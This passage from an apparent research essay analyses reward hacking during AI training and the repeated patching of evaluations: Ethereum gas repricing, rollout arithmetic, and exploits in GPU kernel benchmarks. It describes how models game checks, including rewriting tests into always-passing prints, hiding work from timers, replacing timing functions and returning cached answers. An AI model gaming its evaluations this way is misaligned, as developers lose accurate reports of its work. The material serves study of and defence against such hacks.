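Under these conditions, improvement continues until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. That point is the optimum in the example but need not be in general. To guarantee the optimum, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also require the robot to leave every attribute outside the proxy unchanged. An agent that met this requirement would never shift work to an uncharged resource, so a developer would have little left to patch.

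The human in their model also knows far more than a developer usually does. She sees the whole state of the world at each update and can rank all L attributes, and she leaves some out only because the proxy has room for no more than J. A developer can easily add a line to a ledger but generally doesn't know which line to add. The result is encouraging for a team that already monitors every resource and only has to decide what to charge for, but it guarantees nothing about a channel that nobody monitors.

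### Whether new tools add channels faster than developers add checks

That model fixes the number of attributes, so a ledger that kept growing would eventually include them all. Wang and Huang argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) that for agents, the number grows as they receive more tools.

They start from an agent that divides limited effort among N dimensions of quality, of which the evaluation covers K. The developer gives dimension i a weight w_i, and the evaluation rewards it with weight r_i. The agent behaves as if the weight were

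- λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i, if the evaluation covers the dimension
- (1 − λ)w_i, if it does not

λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation, rather than the developer's actual aims, drives the agent's behaviour. Proposition 1 states that if effort has diminishing returns and K is smaller than N, the agent puts less effort into uncovered dimensions than the developer would choose. The reasoning is that uncovered dimensions lose the largest share of their proper weight, so the agent shifts its fixed budget of effort towards the others.

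Suppose the only two dimensions are saving tokens and saving processor time. They matter equally, quality is the square root of effort, and the ledger covers only tokens, with r = w = 1. The developer would want effort split evenly. At λ = 0.5, the agent puts 80% of its effort into saving tokens and 20% into saving processor time, and total quality is 5% below the best possible. At λ = 0.9, the split is 99 to 1 and the loss is 23%. In this model, the distortion always favors saving tokens, but its size can range from tolerable to serious.

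Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium, not a bug that developers can correct. But Proposition 1 alone doesn't rule out correcting it one dimension at a time. If N stayed fixed, each patch that added a dimension to the evaluation would raise K by one, and the process would end after N − K patches.

Proposition 2 is their argument that N doesn't stay the same. They assume that an agent with T tools has at least

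T + aT(T − 1)/2

dimensions of quality, one for each tool and one for each pair of tools that interact, where a is the share of pairs that do. Checks cost money, so if spending on them grows more slowly than the square of T, the share of dimensions they can cover falls towards zero. The table shows the largest possible coverage for two illustrative values of a, when a developer can afford two checks per tool.

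| Tools | Checks | Possible coverage, a = 0.1 | Possible coverage, a = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 100 | 58% | 100% |
| 200 | 400 | 18% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 4% | 33% |

Complete coverage is possible with up to 21 tools if a = 0.1, and with up to 201 if a = 0.01. So whether the proposition matters for a real agent depends heavily on the value of a, which Wang and Huang do not estimate.

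They justify the interaction assumption by arguing that each pair of tools can raise its own question, such as whether the agent correctly used one tool's output as the other's input. They exclude a = 0 because combining tools would then have no advantage. This is a good reason to think that some tools interact, but the proposition also requires the share of interacting pairs to stay above some fixed level however many tools there are. At a = 0.1, a tool interacts with about one other in a set of 10 and with about 20 in a set of 200. If each tool instead interacted with five others in a set of any size, there would be 3.5 dimensions per tool, and four checks per tool would always be enough.

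The assumption is weaker still for physical resources, because these add up. A search tool and a compiler can together use memory in ways that neither could alone, but they share one machine's memory and the total is still a number of bytes. New pairs of tools multiply the channels without adding to the list of quantities. Pairs matter more for access. An agent that can both read files and send web requests may be able to find a password and then use it, which it could not do with either tool alone.

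This suggests replying to Wang and Huang that one meter at the point of supply covers many channels at once. They consider a similar objection, about a single evaluator that judges everything an agent did, and answer that one overall score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback and leaves it free to vary the others. That answer is strong when the developer cares about the other dimensions. But a developer who wants to limit total energy use doesn't mind how the agent divides a given total among its programs, so a single number is enough. Wang and Huang exclude cases where quality has only one dimension or the evaluation covers every dimension, and call both unrealistic for complex tasks in general. Full coverage is realistic in the narrow case of energy use on a metered machine.

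They also acknowledge that effort to improve a measured dimension can improve an unmeasured one. An agent that reasons in fewer tokens normally saves electricity too, which helps explain why ledgers that track only a few resources work as well as they do. The benefit disappears when an agent saves tokens by using more electricity, as with a brute-force search on 64 processors.

Wang and Huang report no experiments. They propose giving the same model tool sets of different sizes and checking whether quality on unevaluated dimensions falls further as the number of tools grows. A version of this experiment that recorded uncharged resource use would directly test their argument as it applies to resource accounting.

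### Repairing Ethereum's price list, 2016–2026

Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared database that many computers maintain, and it also runs programs. It has a published price list for computation, which its developers have repaired entry by entry for ten years. Each type of instruction has a price in units called gas, such as 3 for an addition or 20,000 for storing a new value. Users pay for the gas their programs use, and each block, or batch of transactions, has a gas limit. If an instruction's price is too low, someone can use it to keep every computer in the network busy for far longer than the limit should allow. The people who looked for such instructions were attackers and researchers, not agents in training, so the case is evidence about whether a price list can be completed, but provides little evidence about how a policy moves between loopholes.

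*Broken Metre* (Perez and Livshits, 2020) describes the attacks that led to the first repair. In September 2016, an attacker flooded the network with calls to an instruction that looks up the size of a program's code. Each call cost 20 gas but forced computers to search their disks. When Perez and Livshits replayed the transactions, each took 20 to 80 seconds, compared with a few milliseconds for an average one. Soon afterwards, an attacker used an instruction that destroys a program. It cost nothing and could create a new account each time, and these accounts filled the computers' memory.

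In October, the Ethereum Foundation (2016) announced new prices and a later upgrade to remove the empty accounts. The new prices raised the cost of both instructions. The switch from one instruction to the other happened before the repricing, so the repricing didn't cause it. The table lists some of the repairs since then. The last two rows are part of Glamsterdam, an upgrade still in testing.

| Date | Operation | Old price | New price |
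|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Look up code size | 20 | 700 |
| October 2016 | Read a stored value | 50 | 200 |
| Late 2016 | Exponentiation, per byte of the exponent | 10 | 50 |
| 2019 | Read a stored value | 200 | 800 |
| April 2021 | Read a stored value for the first time in a transaction | 800 | 2,100 |
| April 2021 | Look up code size for the first time in a transaction | 700 | 2,600 |
| Glamsterdam | Look up code size for the first time in a transaction | 2,600 | 3,100 |
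| Glamsterdam | Change a stored value, excluding the cost of access | 2,800 | 10,000 |

The 2016 repricing improved the list but did not complete it. Perez and Livshits compared 100,000 blocks from before the repricing with 100,000 from after it. The correlation between gas and storage rose from 0.78 to 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the correlation between gas and memory rose from 0.55 to 0.76. The repricing had dealt with the resources used in the attacks, but the correlation between gas and processor time stayed at about 0.5.

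Some repairs created new inconsistencies. In *EIP-160*, Buterin (2016) proposed the higher price for exponentiation after benchmarks suggested that it was underpriced by a factor of four to eight. Perez and Livshits found that, in transactions from early 2018, an average exponentiation cost about ten times as much as a division but ran 40% faster.

They then automated the search for underpriced programs. Their genetic algorithm began with random programs of about 4,000 instructions, in which slow, cheap instructions were more common. It repeatedly recombined and altered them to minimize the gas used per second of running time. An average transaction on their machine used 20 million gas per second. The first generation of programs already used only 1.25 million, and the 243rd used 107,000. At that rate, a block with 9.9 million gas of these programs took about 93 seconds to run, while the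 network produced a new block about every 13 seconds. An attacker could have made ordinary computers fall behind for about 74 cents per block.

The programs that the search produced relied mainly on instructions whose prices developers had already raised, in 2016 or in a later revision. The price of looking up an account's balance, for example, had risen from 20 gas to 400 and was still too low. The programs also often used an instruction that retrieves the identifier of an earlier block. It still cost 20 gas, although a proposal to raise this to 800 had been waiting for more than two years.

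Perez and Livshits also found that large programs ran 24 to 33 times faster when the data they needed was already in memory, so no fixed price for reading data could be right in both cases. After they reported the attack in October 2019, geth, an Ethereum program, got faster storage access, which cut the running time of their test from 76 seconds to 3. This closed the gap between the price of reading data and the time it took, without raising the price.

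ChainSecurity, a company that audits blockchain programs, looked for a more reliable attack. Its *Ethereum State Problems* (2021) describes a program that only looks up the balances of accounts that don't exist. One block of these lookups took 75 to 90 seconds to process, and still took more than 30 after the 2019 repricing. The 2021 repricing aimed to cut the longest possible processing time to about a third. *EIP-2929* presents it as a short-term measure against the most effective attack then known. The repricing also introduced a much lower price for data that a transaction had already accessed, which partly addressed the problem of a single fixed price.

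The price of reading a stored value had to be raised three times because the database kept growing and searches of it became slower. *The Economics of Smart Contracts* (2019) pointed out this weakness in the 2019 repricing, which replaced one constant with another while the true cost kept rising. Silva, Ng and Dietrichs (2025), in *EIP-8038*, give the same reason for the Glamsterdam prices, which also charge for a database read that the earlier price list had missed. Looking up the size of a program's code, the instruction used in the first attack in 2016, takes two reads, but its 2021 price was the same as for operations that need only one. Chowdhary (2026), in *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15*, reports that the new prices will go to a test network unchanged on 15 December 2026.

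Some resources that didn't matter when the price list was written have since become important. Some newer networks run Ethereum programs elsewhere and produce a mathematical proof that the programs ran correctly, which takes a lot of computation. *Unaligned Incentives* (2025) measured this work in processor cycles per unit of gas. The median instruction needed 369, one cryptographic operation needed 2,962, and several storage operations needed about 1 or less. The storage prices may suit the disks they were meant for, but the list as a whole is a poor guide to how much computation proofs need.

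This patch loop has not converged in ten years, in the sense that new loopholes are still being found, even though the list has only about 100 instructions and the network records all of them. An agent with a command line has a far less orderly set of options. But the damage from known attacks did shrink. The time for the worst blocks fell from over a minute to about 30 seconds in ChainSecurity's test, and better software cut the time for Perez and Livshits' programs to 3 seconds. These figures come from different attacks and machines, so they don't form a single trend, but they are more consistent with patching that needs permanent upkeep than with patching that achieves nothing.

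Ethereum also faces a constraint that most agent developers do not. All its computers must calculate the same cost for a program, even though they run at different speeds, so the network cannot charge for measured time. Silva and colleagues instead time each operation on several versions of the Ethereum software and generally set its price by the slowest. A developer training an agent can measure the processor time of each rollout and charge for that. If a database grows and searching it takes longer, the charge rises without anyone having to notice the change or update a list of charges.

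## How the strength of training changes the outcome

What a search finds depends on how strong it is. The longer Perez and Livshits searched for underpriced Ethereum programs, the more extreme the ones they found. The constructed examples represented search strength with a single number, b. In practice, a developer can train an agent harder by collecting more rollouts, letting the policy move further from the starting model, training for longer or starting with a more capable model. The first three tend to lengthen a patch loop, while a more capable model can lengthen or shorten it, depending on what the loophole replaces.

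### How many rollouts it takes to find a channel

If a policy uses a channel with probability p in each rollout, the chance that the channel appears at least once in n rollouts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

*Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, samples 4,096 to 8,192 responses in each step of reinforcement learning. The table gives the chance that a channel appears within 100 steps when each step samples 256 responses (typical of small experiments), 8,192, or a hypothetical 25,000.

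| Rollouts per step | One-in-10,000 channel | One-in-a-million channel | One-in-100-million channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 92% | 2.5% | 0.03% |
| 8,192 | >99.9% | 56% | 0.8% |
| 25,000 | >99.9% | 92% | 2.5% |

A loophole that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many rollouts to have the same chance of being discovered. If the starting probabilities of an agent's loopholes were spread evenly over orders of magnitude, with as many between one in a million and one in 10 million as between one in 10 million and one in 100 million, each tenfold increase in rollouts would add about the same number of loopholes to the list. The real distribution of these probabilities for resource-use loopholes is unknown, and it greatly affects how long a patch loop runs.

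By the same arithmetic, finding no new loopholes only limits how often the policy could be using one, and that limit depends on how many rollouts were checked. A developer who checks all 819,200 rollouts from 100 training steps of 8,192 rollouts each and never sees a particular channel can be 95% confident only that the policy uses it less than about once in 270,000 rollouts.

The formula assumes that p stays constant, but training can raise or lower it before the channel appears. A single appearance may also have little effect, depending on the rest of the group. If one rollout in a group of 16 finds a hack and gets a reward of 1 while the other 15 fail and get 0, its advantage is √15, or about 3.9. If half the group succeeds, each success has an advantage of 1. A hack is therefore reinforced almost four times as strongly on a task the agent cannot otherwise solve as on one where half the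 group succeeds.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measured how long such a push takes to build up. The company asked a 1-billion-parameter model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word, which was different in each run. Each step used 128 responses.

| Rewarded word | Share of responses at the start | Steps until half of responses contain it |
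|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% by step 100 and was still climbing. Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is too rare to be exploited and that rarer ones only take longer, which is a broader claim than the data support. At this batch size, a word in 0.16% of responses turns up about once every five steps, but a one-in-a-million word would take about 7,800 steps on average to appear once, so a small run would be safe from it for most practical purposes.

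In larger experiments too, more rollouts per problem can make hacking start sooner. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs in which small models solved programming problems and could cheat, for instance by writing their own test function. They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of rollouts cheat. Raising the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 32 or 64 could make onset earlier, which they attribute to faster discovery of rare hacks. But a step with 64 rollouts per problem contains four times as many rollouts as one with 16, so a run with 64 would have to reach onset in less than a quarter of the steps to get there after fewer rollouts.

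### Whether the hack or honest work spreads

Once the policy has found a hack, the hack competes with honest solutions for the same reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this competition for an automatic check that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. They divide responses into correct answers, hacks (wrong answers that the check accepts) and rejected answers. Let v be the share of all responses that the check accepts, which is also the average reward, and h the share of accepted responses that are hacks. The share of responses that are correct is then v(1 − h), and it changes at the rate

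(1 − h)v′ − vh′

where v′ and h′ are the rates at which v and h change. The first term is the correctness gained because the check accepts more answers, and the second is the correctness lost because accepted answers shift towards hacks. Proposition 3.1 states that training passes through an earlier and a later point between which reward rises and correctness falls if, and only if, vh′ exceeds (1 − h)v′ at some moment.

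Suppose the check accepts 60% of responses and 40% of those are hacks, so 36% of all responses are correct. If a little more training raises acceptance by 2 points and the share of hacks among accepted responses by 3, correctness gains about 1.2 points from the higher acceptance but loses about 1.8 to the extra hacks. Reward rises to 62% while correctness falls to about 35%.

The check rewards hacks and correct answers equally, so it is less obvious why h should change at all. At the optimum of training with a drift penalty, strategies with equal rewards keep their starting ratio. Moya and colleagues instead follow the policy as its parameters change gradually, with no drift penalty, and find two effects. First, hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so a common hack reinforces itself. Second, correct answers, hacks and rejected answers all depend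 on the same parameters, so a change that makes correct answers more likely relative to rejected ones may favour hacks even more or may work against them.

The first effect is clearest in the simplest case, where the policy chooses among one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer, with a separate adjustable score for each. Their growth condition (Proposition 3.2) then reduces to h > ½, so whichever of the two accepted answers is more common increases its lead. With several hacks, the correct answer gains on every hack that is less common than itself, so a developer would have to patch only the hacks that are more common than the correct answer. A patch loop can therefore converge, in the sense that the policy stops favouring loopholes, while many loopholes remain open. However, it is harder for the correct answer to gain on a loophole in a cost ledger, because exploiting the loophole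 usually earns more reward than honest work.

When responses share parameters, the threshold moves. In simulations with a simple policy, Moya and colleagues found that correctness and reward rose together when hacks initially made up 10% of accepted responses. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. They also trained a 0.5-billion-parameter language model to rewrite digits according to rules, with a check that covered only the last two digits. They prepared the model with equal numbers of correct and hacked examples. After 20 rounds, the check accepted 99.4% of its answers, but only 2.2% of all its answers were correct.

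Moya and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, for experiments in which stronger optimization of an imperfect reward caused more damage. The effect was less uniform in the later simulations, where more training on the same kind of flawed check helped or harmed depending on how common hacks were at the start.

Models can also switch between hacking and trying to solve the problems during a run. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two models of 3 and 4 billion parameters on medium and hard programming problems. They allowed the models to rewrite the function that tested their solutions, but never prompted them to. For about the first ten steps, many rollouts rewrote the tests and still failed, because the new tests contained real checks that the models' solutions could not pass. From about step 10 to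 step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems. They then returned to rewriting the tests, but replaced the checks with print statements that always pass, and this hack became dominant. The pattern held across five random seeds for both models.

Nobody patched anything in these runs, yet by step 20 the policy appeared to have stopped using the loophole. A developer who had applied a patch at step 10 would have seen hacking decline, attributed the decline to the patch, and perhaps stopped looking.

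Wu and Tang think the models return to hacking because they earn too little reward from honest solutions. When given easier problems, the 4-billion-parameter model kept solving them honestly and never went back to hacking, although the smaller model did. Wu and Tang also capped the number of correct rollouts that could influence each update. Lowering the cap in stages from 50 to 10 made successful hacking appear earlier in both models.

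A model can learn an unintended reward faster when the stated task is too easy, as well as when it is too hard. In further experiments, Prime Intellect secretly rewarded the word "silver" in short texts that also had to satisfy a list of stated rules. The word spread to half of responses in 38 steps when the model had to satisfy every rule at once, which it almost never managed. It took 47 steps when the model had only one very easy rule, and 77 when it had seven rules and could improve at them gradually. If every rollout gets the same score on the stated task, whether zero or full marks, only the hidden word makes their rewards differ.

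A patch can make this worse. When Prime Intellect added a rule against the letter "v", which "silver" contains, the hack spread more readily. Many ordinary words also contain a "v", so the rule limited the reward available to honest writing but left the hidden reward unchanged. A developer who closes a loophole by banning a useful tool or tightening a limit should check that the agent can still succeed under the new rule.

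The order of tasks has a similar effect. Deng and colleagues found that starting with easy problems led to earlier hacking than many other orders did, possibly because the hard problems then came together late in training, when few honest solutions were left to compete with hacks. They used a simulator fitted to smaller runs to pick four orders of the same problems, which delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary orders. Reordering tasks can apparently slow a patch loop considerably, even if the developer closes no loopholes.

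### Training for longer

A longer run samples more rollouts and gives the policy more time to reinforce whatever it finds, but the number of updates is a poor measure of length. In *Two Clocks*, Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a mathematics model with different batch sizes and removed the usual limit on how far each batch of data can move the policy. They increased the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, with the square root of the batch size. Runs with 512 responses per batch collapsed after 648 updates and runs with 4,096 after 56 to 80, but both had used 30,000 to 50,000 responses. Their theoretical model predicts that the number of responses before collapse is proportional to √m/η, where m is the number of responses per update and η is the learning rate, so halving the learning rate without changing the batch size doubles that number.

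They studied collapsing accuracy, not loopholes, so their numbers do not apply here, but the same comparison problem arises in a patch loop. "We trained for 500 steps after the last patch and found nothing" means little without the batch size and learning rate. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, the simulated and real onsets matched exactly for a learning rate less than half the usual one, most likely because hacking never became dominant before those runs ended. Onsets also vary by chance. When they split ten runs of the same recipe into two groups of five, the groups' typical onsets differed by 24% on average.

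Stopping training early can avoid hacks that take a long time to spread, but it also gives up legitimate improvement. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that its training recipe for MAI-Thinking-1, a trillion-parameter model, sustained log-linear improvement over a long period, meaning that each doubling of training added roughly the same gain. As long as this holds, developers have a strong reason to continue training. If loopholes are also spread evenly over orders of magnitude of training, each doubling adds roughly the same number of them.

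The clearest comparison between large models with different amounts of reinforcement learning comes from *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and initial text training. V3 then learned mainly by imitating example answers, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. On the same tasks, V3 used exploits in 0.6% of attempts (95% confidence interval 0.1–2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0–18.5%). The gap was 12 to 15 percentage points in each of four task families.

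The paper treats this as strong evidence of an association, not a clean test of reinforcement learning, because the models differ in everything that followed the initial training. R1-Zero skipped the imitation stage and also received more reinforcement learning, and either difference could explain part of the gap. If reinforcement learning is responsible, it affects future patch loops as well as the current one. A developer who continues training a model like R1-Zero starts with a policy that already tries exploits more than 20 times as often, and the higher that starting probability is, the fewer rollouts are needed to find a channel.

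### Staying near the starting model

The drift penalty affects rare channels much less than the number of rollouts does. Suppose a channel earns 0.5 more than honest work, and the policy almost always does honest work at the start. By the earlier inequality, a one-in-a-million channel outweighs honest work once b falls below 0.036, and a one-in-100-million channel does once b falls below 0.027. The rarer channel takes 100 times as many rollouts to find, but b only has to be 25% lower for it to outweigh honest work. In realistic runs, the main protection against very rare channels is that the policy never samples them.

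A strong drift penalty also limits how much the agent learns to solve the task honestly. Suppose an agent initially solves a task honestly in 1% of attempts, earning a reward of 1, and uses a loophole that earns 1.5 in one attempt in a million. Everything else earns 0. At b = 0.3, the agent would end up solving the task honestly in only 22% of attempts, which is safe but not very useful. At b = 0.1, honest solutions would make up 98% of attempts and the loophole about 1.5%. At b = 0.05, the loophole would make up 69%. Some values of b therefore let the agent learn the task and mostly leave the loophole alone, but they exist because honest solutions began 10,000 times more common than use of the loophole. If both began at 1%, the agent would end up using the loophole more often than solving the task honestly at every value of b.

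Moya and colleagues prove more generally that no method relying only on the policy and the check's verdicts can guarantee fewer hacks without also reducing correct answers, because two tasks can produce identical training records and differ in which accepted answers are right. This limit applies to keeping the policy close to its starting point. In their digit experiment, they added extra information by auditing a random quarter of accepted answers and training the model against the hacks the audits identified. With audits, 95.2% of the model's answers were correct, compared with 2.2% without them.

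In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. They set the drift penalty to zero so that the model could change freely. They later tried a small penalty because long runs were degenerating into nonsense, but it slowed learning and did not make training more stable.

### More capable models

Baronio and colleagues also provide the best example of a stronger model hacking less. Their early experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model, which often cheated by calling the existing implementation it was supposed to replace. They suggest that these answers were probably the only ones that received any reward, so training reinforced them disproportionately. Their main remedy was switching to a 32-billion-parameter model that could write some working kernels from the start.

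This helps because of how their reward is calculated. An incorrect kernel earns 0, and a correct one earns 0.3 plus its speed relative to the existing implementation. A copy that runs at the original speed would therefore earn about 1.3, while a genuine kernel half as fast earns 0.8. Copying earns more until the model can write kernels faster than the original, and its advantage shrinks as the model can do so more often.

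The larger model needed less patching, but it still found a loophole. On tasks that required it to combine several operations into one kernel, it combined the simple ones and left the compute-heavy ones, which were the point of the tasks, unchanged. Baronio and colleagues closed this loophole with a rule that gave a score of zero to any answer that used the standard library's functions.

A model can also be too weak to find a hack. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to make models of 8 and 14 billion parameters learn exploits through reinforcement learning. The models learned them very slowly, if at all, unless explicitly told to look for them. Llama models were considerably worse at finding exploits, even when told to. Yet one of Wu and Tang's two models, a 3-billion-parameter Llama, learned to rewrite its tests within a few dozen steps. The capability needed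 to find a loophole depends on the loophole, and nearly any model can find a trivial one.

Among finished models, capability alone is a poor predictor of how often a model uses exploits. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, OpenAI's o3 completed 87.9% of tasks and used exploits in 11.8% of attempts, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% and used none. Making the tasks harder without changing the available exploits increased exploit rates for all 13 models tested, including Claude Opus 4.5, which rose to 1.2%, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which rose from 13.9% to 22.3%. Successful honest solutions to the harder tasks took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. All of these models predate the current generation, but the result agrees with the training experiments in that exploit rates depend on how difficult honest work is for the particular model. A developer who moves to a stronger model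 and then gives it harder tasks may therefore lose the reduction in exploits.

Developers generally make that trade. In a review of security incidents involving its own models, Anthropic writes that reward hacking in reinforcement learning gets harder to reduce as models advance. According to Deng and colleagues, the company has also reported that hacks and loopholes began to appear faster than it could filter or fix them.

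An agent has less to gain from copying an existing kernel or rewriting a test as it becomes able to do the task itself. But even an agent that succeeds every time still gains by moving work to a processor the ledger doesn't count. Once it has mastered the task, training can only reward it for lowering the resource use that the ledger records. This resembles Prime Intellect's run with one very easy rule, where the hidden word spread faster than when the model still had something to learn.

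This strengthens the case for Kim and colleagues' practice of discarding groups with uniform results, because those groups have no differences in task success to outweigh the effect of a loophole in the ledger. The drawback is that the practice also discards mastered tasks, where economising is safest.

### Which changes lengthen the list of patches

More rollouts and longer training expose rarer channels, so both increase the number of patches, at a rate that depends on how many rare channels the environment contains. A stronger drift penalty reduces the number of channels to patch but slows honest learning. Greater capability removes loopholes that substitute for doing the task, provided the tasks do not get harder at the same pace, but it also adds loopholes that only a capable agent can find. In resource accounting, I expect greater capability to add more loopholes than it removes, since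 success at the task does not make an uncharged resource less attractive.

A patch loop that has stopped finding new channels at one training strength can therefore start finding them again at another. Suppose a developer patches a ledger on a small model with 256 rollouts a step until no new channels appear, then trains the full-sized agent with 8,192. The larger run has about the same chance of finding a one-in-3.2-million channel as the small run had of finding a one-in-100,000 channel, and the larger model may be able to use channels that the small one could not. The patches from the small run remain useful, but its failure to find more channels is weak evidence that the larger run will find none.

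## A resource meter patched many times: run time in GPU programming tasks

In tasks that involve writing kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs), a language model receives a working program and tries to write a faster one. Its reward rises as the measured run time falls, and no other resource counts. A program that keeps half its work out of the measurement therefore gets the same reward as one that really takes half the time.

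Since early 2025, researchers have found one loophole after another in these clocks and published fixes. This is the closest well-documented case of a resource account being patched repeatedly. Much of the evidence comes from models prompted to write fast programs or to cheat, and only some from continued training.

### How KernelBench times a program

Most of the published work uses 250 tasks that Ouyang, Guo and colleagues released as *KernelBench* (2025). Each task has a reference program written in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks. A hundred tasks consist of a single operation, such as multiplying two matrices, another hundred combine several operations, and 50 are complete networks. The benchmark compares the outputs of the reference and the model's program on five sets of random inputs, allowing small numerical differences. It then runs each program three times to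 warm up the GPU and 100 times with the clock on, and calculates

speedup = mean time of the reference / mean time of the new program

Timing a GPU is awkward because the main processor doesn't wait for it to finish. It places work in a queue, called a stream, which the GPU works through separately. KernelBench puts one marker in the main stream before the program's work and another after it, and the GPU records the time at each marker. This is a good meter for ordinary programs, and the times for repeated runs of the same program differed by less than 3%.

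The correctness check also worked for ordinary programs. Ouyang and colleagues tried 100 generated kernels on 5 inputs and then on 100, and no kernel passed on some inputs and failed on others, so five inputs were enough to catch mistakes. The experiment did not test whether five inputs would catch a program tailored to pass the check. At the time, even the best models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of tasks.

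### Using time that the clock doesn't record

The simplest loophole is to run the computation where the timer doesn't measure it. A program can send the work to a second stream or a background thread, so the main stream reaches its end marker almost at once. The GPU still does all the work, but the recorded time covers little of it.

A program can also postpone the work by returning an object that looks like an answer but contains only instructions for computing one. The computation happens when the correctness check reads the object, after timing has ended.

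Because the benchmark runs the same program many times, a program can compute an answer once, store it and return the stored copy in the timed runs. A program may also pass without computing the full answer even once. Baronio and colleagues, who trained a kernel-writing model, found that a new kernel could receive memory that still held the reference's output. A kernel that computed only part of the answer passed because the correct numbers were already in that memory. The team fixed this by running the new kernel before the reference.

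Finally, a program can alter the clock, for example by replacing the timing function with one that always returns zero. Since the score is a ratio, slowing the reference works equally well, and it improves the recorded performance while increasing the total computation.

### Early finds and repairs

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, used reinforcement learning to train a model, with speedup as the reward. In their first version, 82 of the 250 generated programs moved work to extra streams, and the overall reported speedup was 18-fold. Changing the prompt was not enough to stop this, so they changed the timer to wait for every stream the program had opened before recording the end time.

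Outside users on GitHub spotted the postponed work, and the team then required every output to be an ordinary block of numbers that already occupies memory. The model also learned to shrink the problem by reducing settings such as the batch size, and to store answers under the memory address of the input. A stored answer is wrong if a new input arrives at the same address, but the check allowed small differences, so a few wrong answers passed.

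Li and colleagues also added defences that don't depend on a particular exploit. They raised the number of random test inputs from 5 to 1,000. When a reward jumps sharply, a second model reviews the code alongside the three most similar cases from a growing database of past hacks. They also limited how much any single high reward can influence a training update. With these repairs, the mean speedup was 3.12 and the median 1.42. A reviewer that checks code only after a sharp jump could still miss a loophole that makes a program look 10% faster.

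Rules about what a program must contain have been easier to get around. *DR. KERNEL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier project that gave no reward to programs without the label that declares a kernel. That project's released model still cheated on about 10% of the single-operation tasks, in some cases by writing a labelled kernel and never running it. Liu and colleagues instead recorded which kernels ran and rejected programs that ran none.

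In their own training, the share of programs that at least matched PyTorch's speed kept rising, but the share that were at least 1.2 times as fast levelled off after about 100 steps. The model often wrote a real kernel for a trivial step, such as a sum, and left the rest to PyTorch. This strategy and the earlier one of adding an unused kernel both satisfy a rule with very little change, as the nearest unblocked strategy argument predicts. However, the strategies come from two different models, so they don't show one policy moving from loophole to loophole. The last strategy is also much less harmful than the first, because the recorded time is accurate and the reward is close to what an unchanged program would earn.

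Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, which maintains the benchmark, also released repairs in *KernelBench v0.1*. The lab enlarged dozens of tasks that ran so quickly that the fixed delay of starting a kernel dominated the measurement. One task's run time rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. The lab also recommended comparing each result with the limits of the hardware. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and an H100 GPU can perform at most 990 trillion a second at the precision the lab assumes, so any time below 0.138 milliseconds must be false. This check catches impossible times even when nobody knows the trick behind them, but it misses false times above the limit. The lab wrote, "Even when we patch known exploits, new ones emerge, often even harder to detect."

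### How common each exploit is

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) give the best frequency figures in *SOL-ExecBench*, a set of 235 newer kernel tasks from NVIDIA. They ran a team of AI agents on every task to produce strong programs for later comparison, and did not ask the agents to cheat. The evaluation system rejected 589 submissions (14.5%).

| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions | Effect on the clock |
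|---|---|---|---|
| Computing at lower precision than the task requires | 259 | 6.4% | None, the program really is faster |
| Replacing timing functions | 134 | 3.3% | Reports a false time |
| Moving work to another stream | 100 | 2.5% | Misses the work |
| Returning stored answers | 67 | 1.6% | Times a copy instead of the computation |
| Other hidden or skipped work | 29 | 0.7% | Misses the work or times a run that skips it |

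About 56% of the rejected submissions interfered with timing. The largest single group left timing alone and ran faster by giving up numerical accuracy, which even a perfect clock would not measure. Lin and colleagues tightened the limits on error but still allow lower precision when the result stays within them.

The table counts only what the defences caught. Its 589 cases also can't be treated as independent discoveries, because after each round the agents could build on one another's accepted programs. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reports that once an agent has used an exploit in one attempt, its later attempts tend to inherit it. Agents that revise earlier work can therefore repeat a successful hack even when the model's weights don't change.

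Some defences also restrict legitimate programs. To stop hidden work, Lin and colleagues ban extra streams, even though programs can use them legitimately to run work in parallel. They accept this restriction because large kernels for language models gain little from such parallelism. Their fix for stored answers is less restrictive. It moves the input to a slightly different memory address before each run, so a program can no longer use the address to identify the input.

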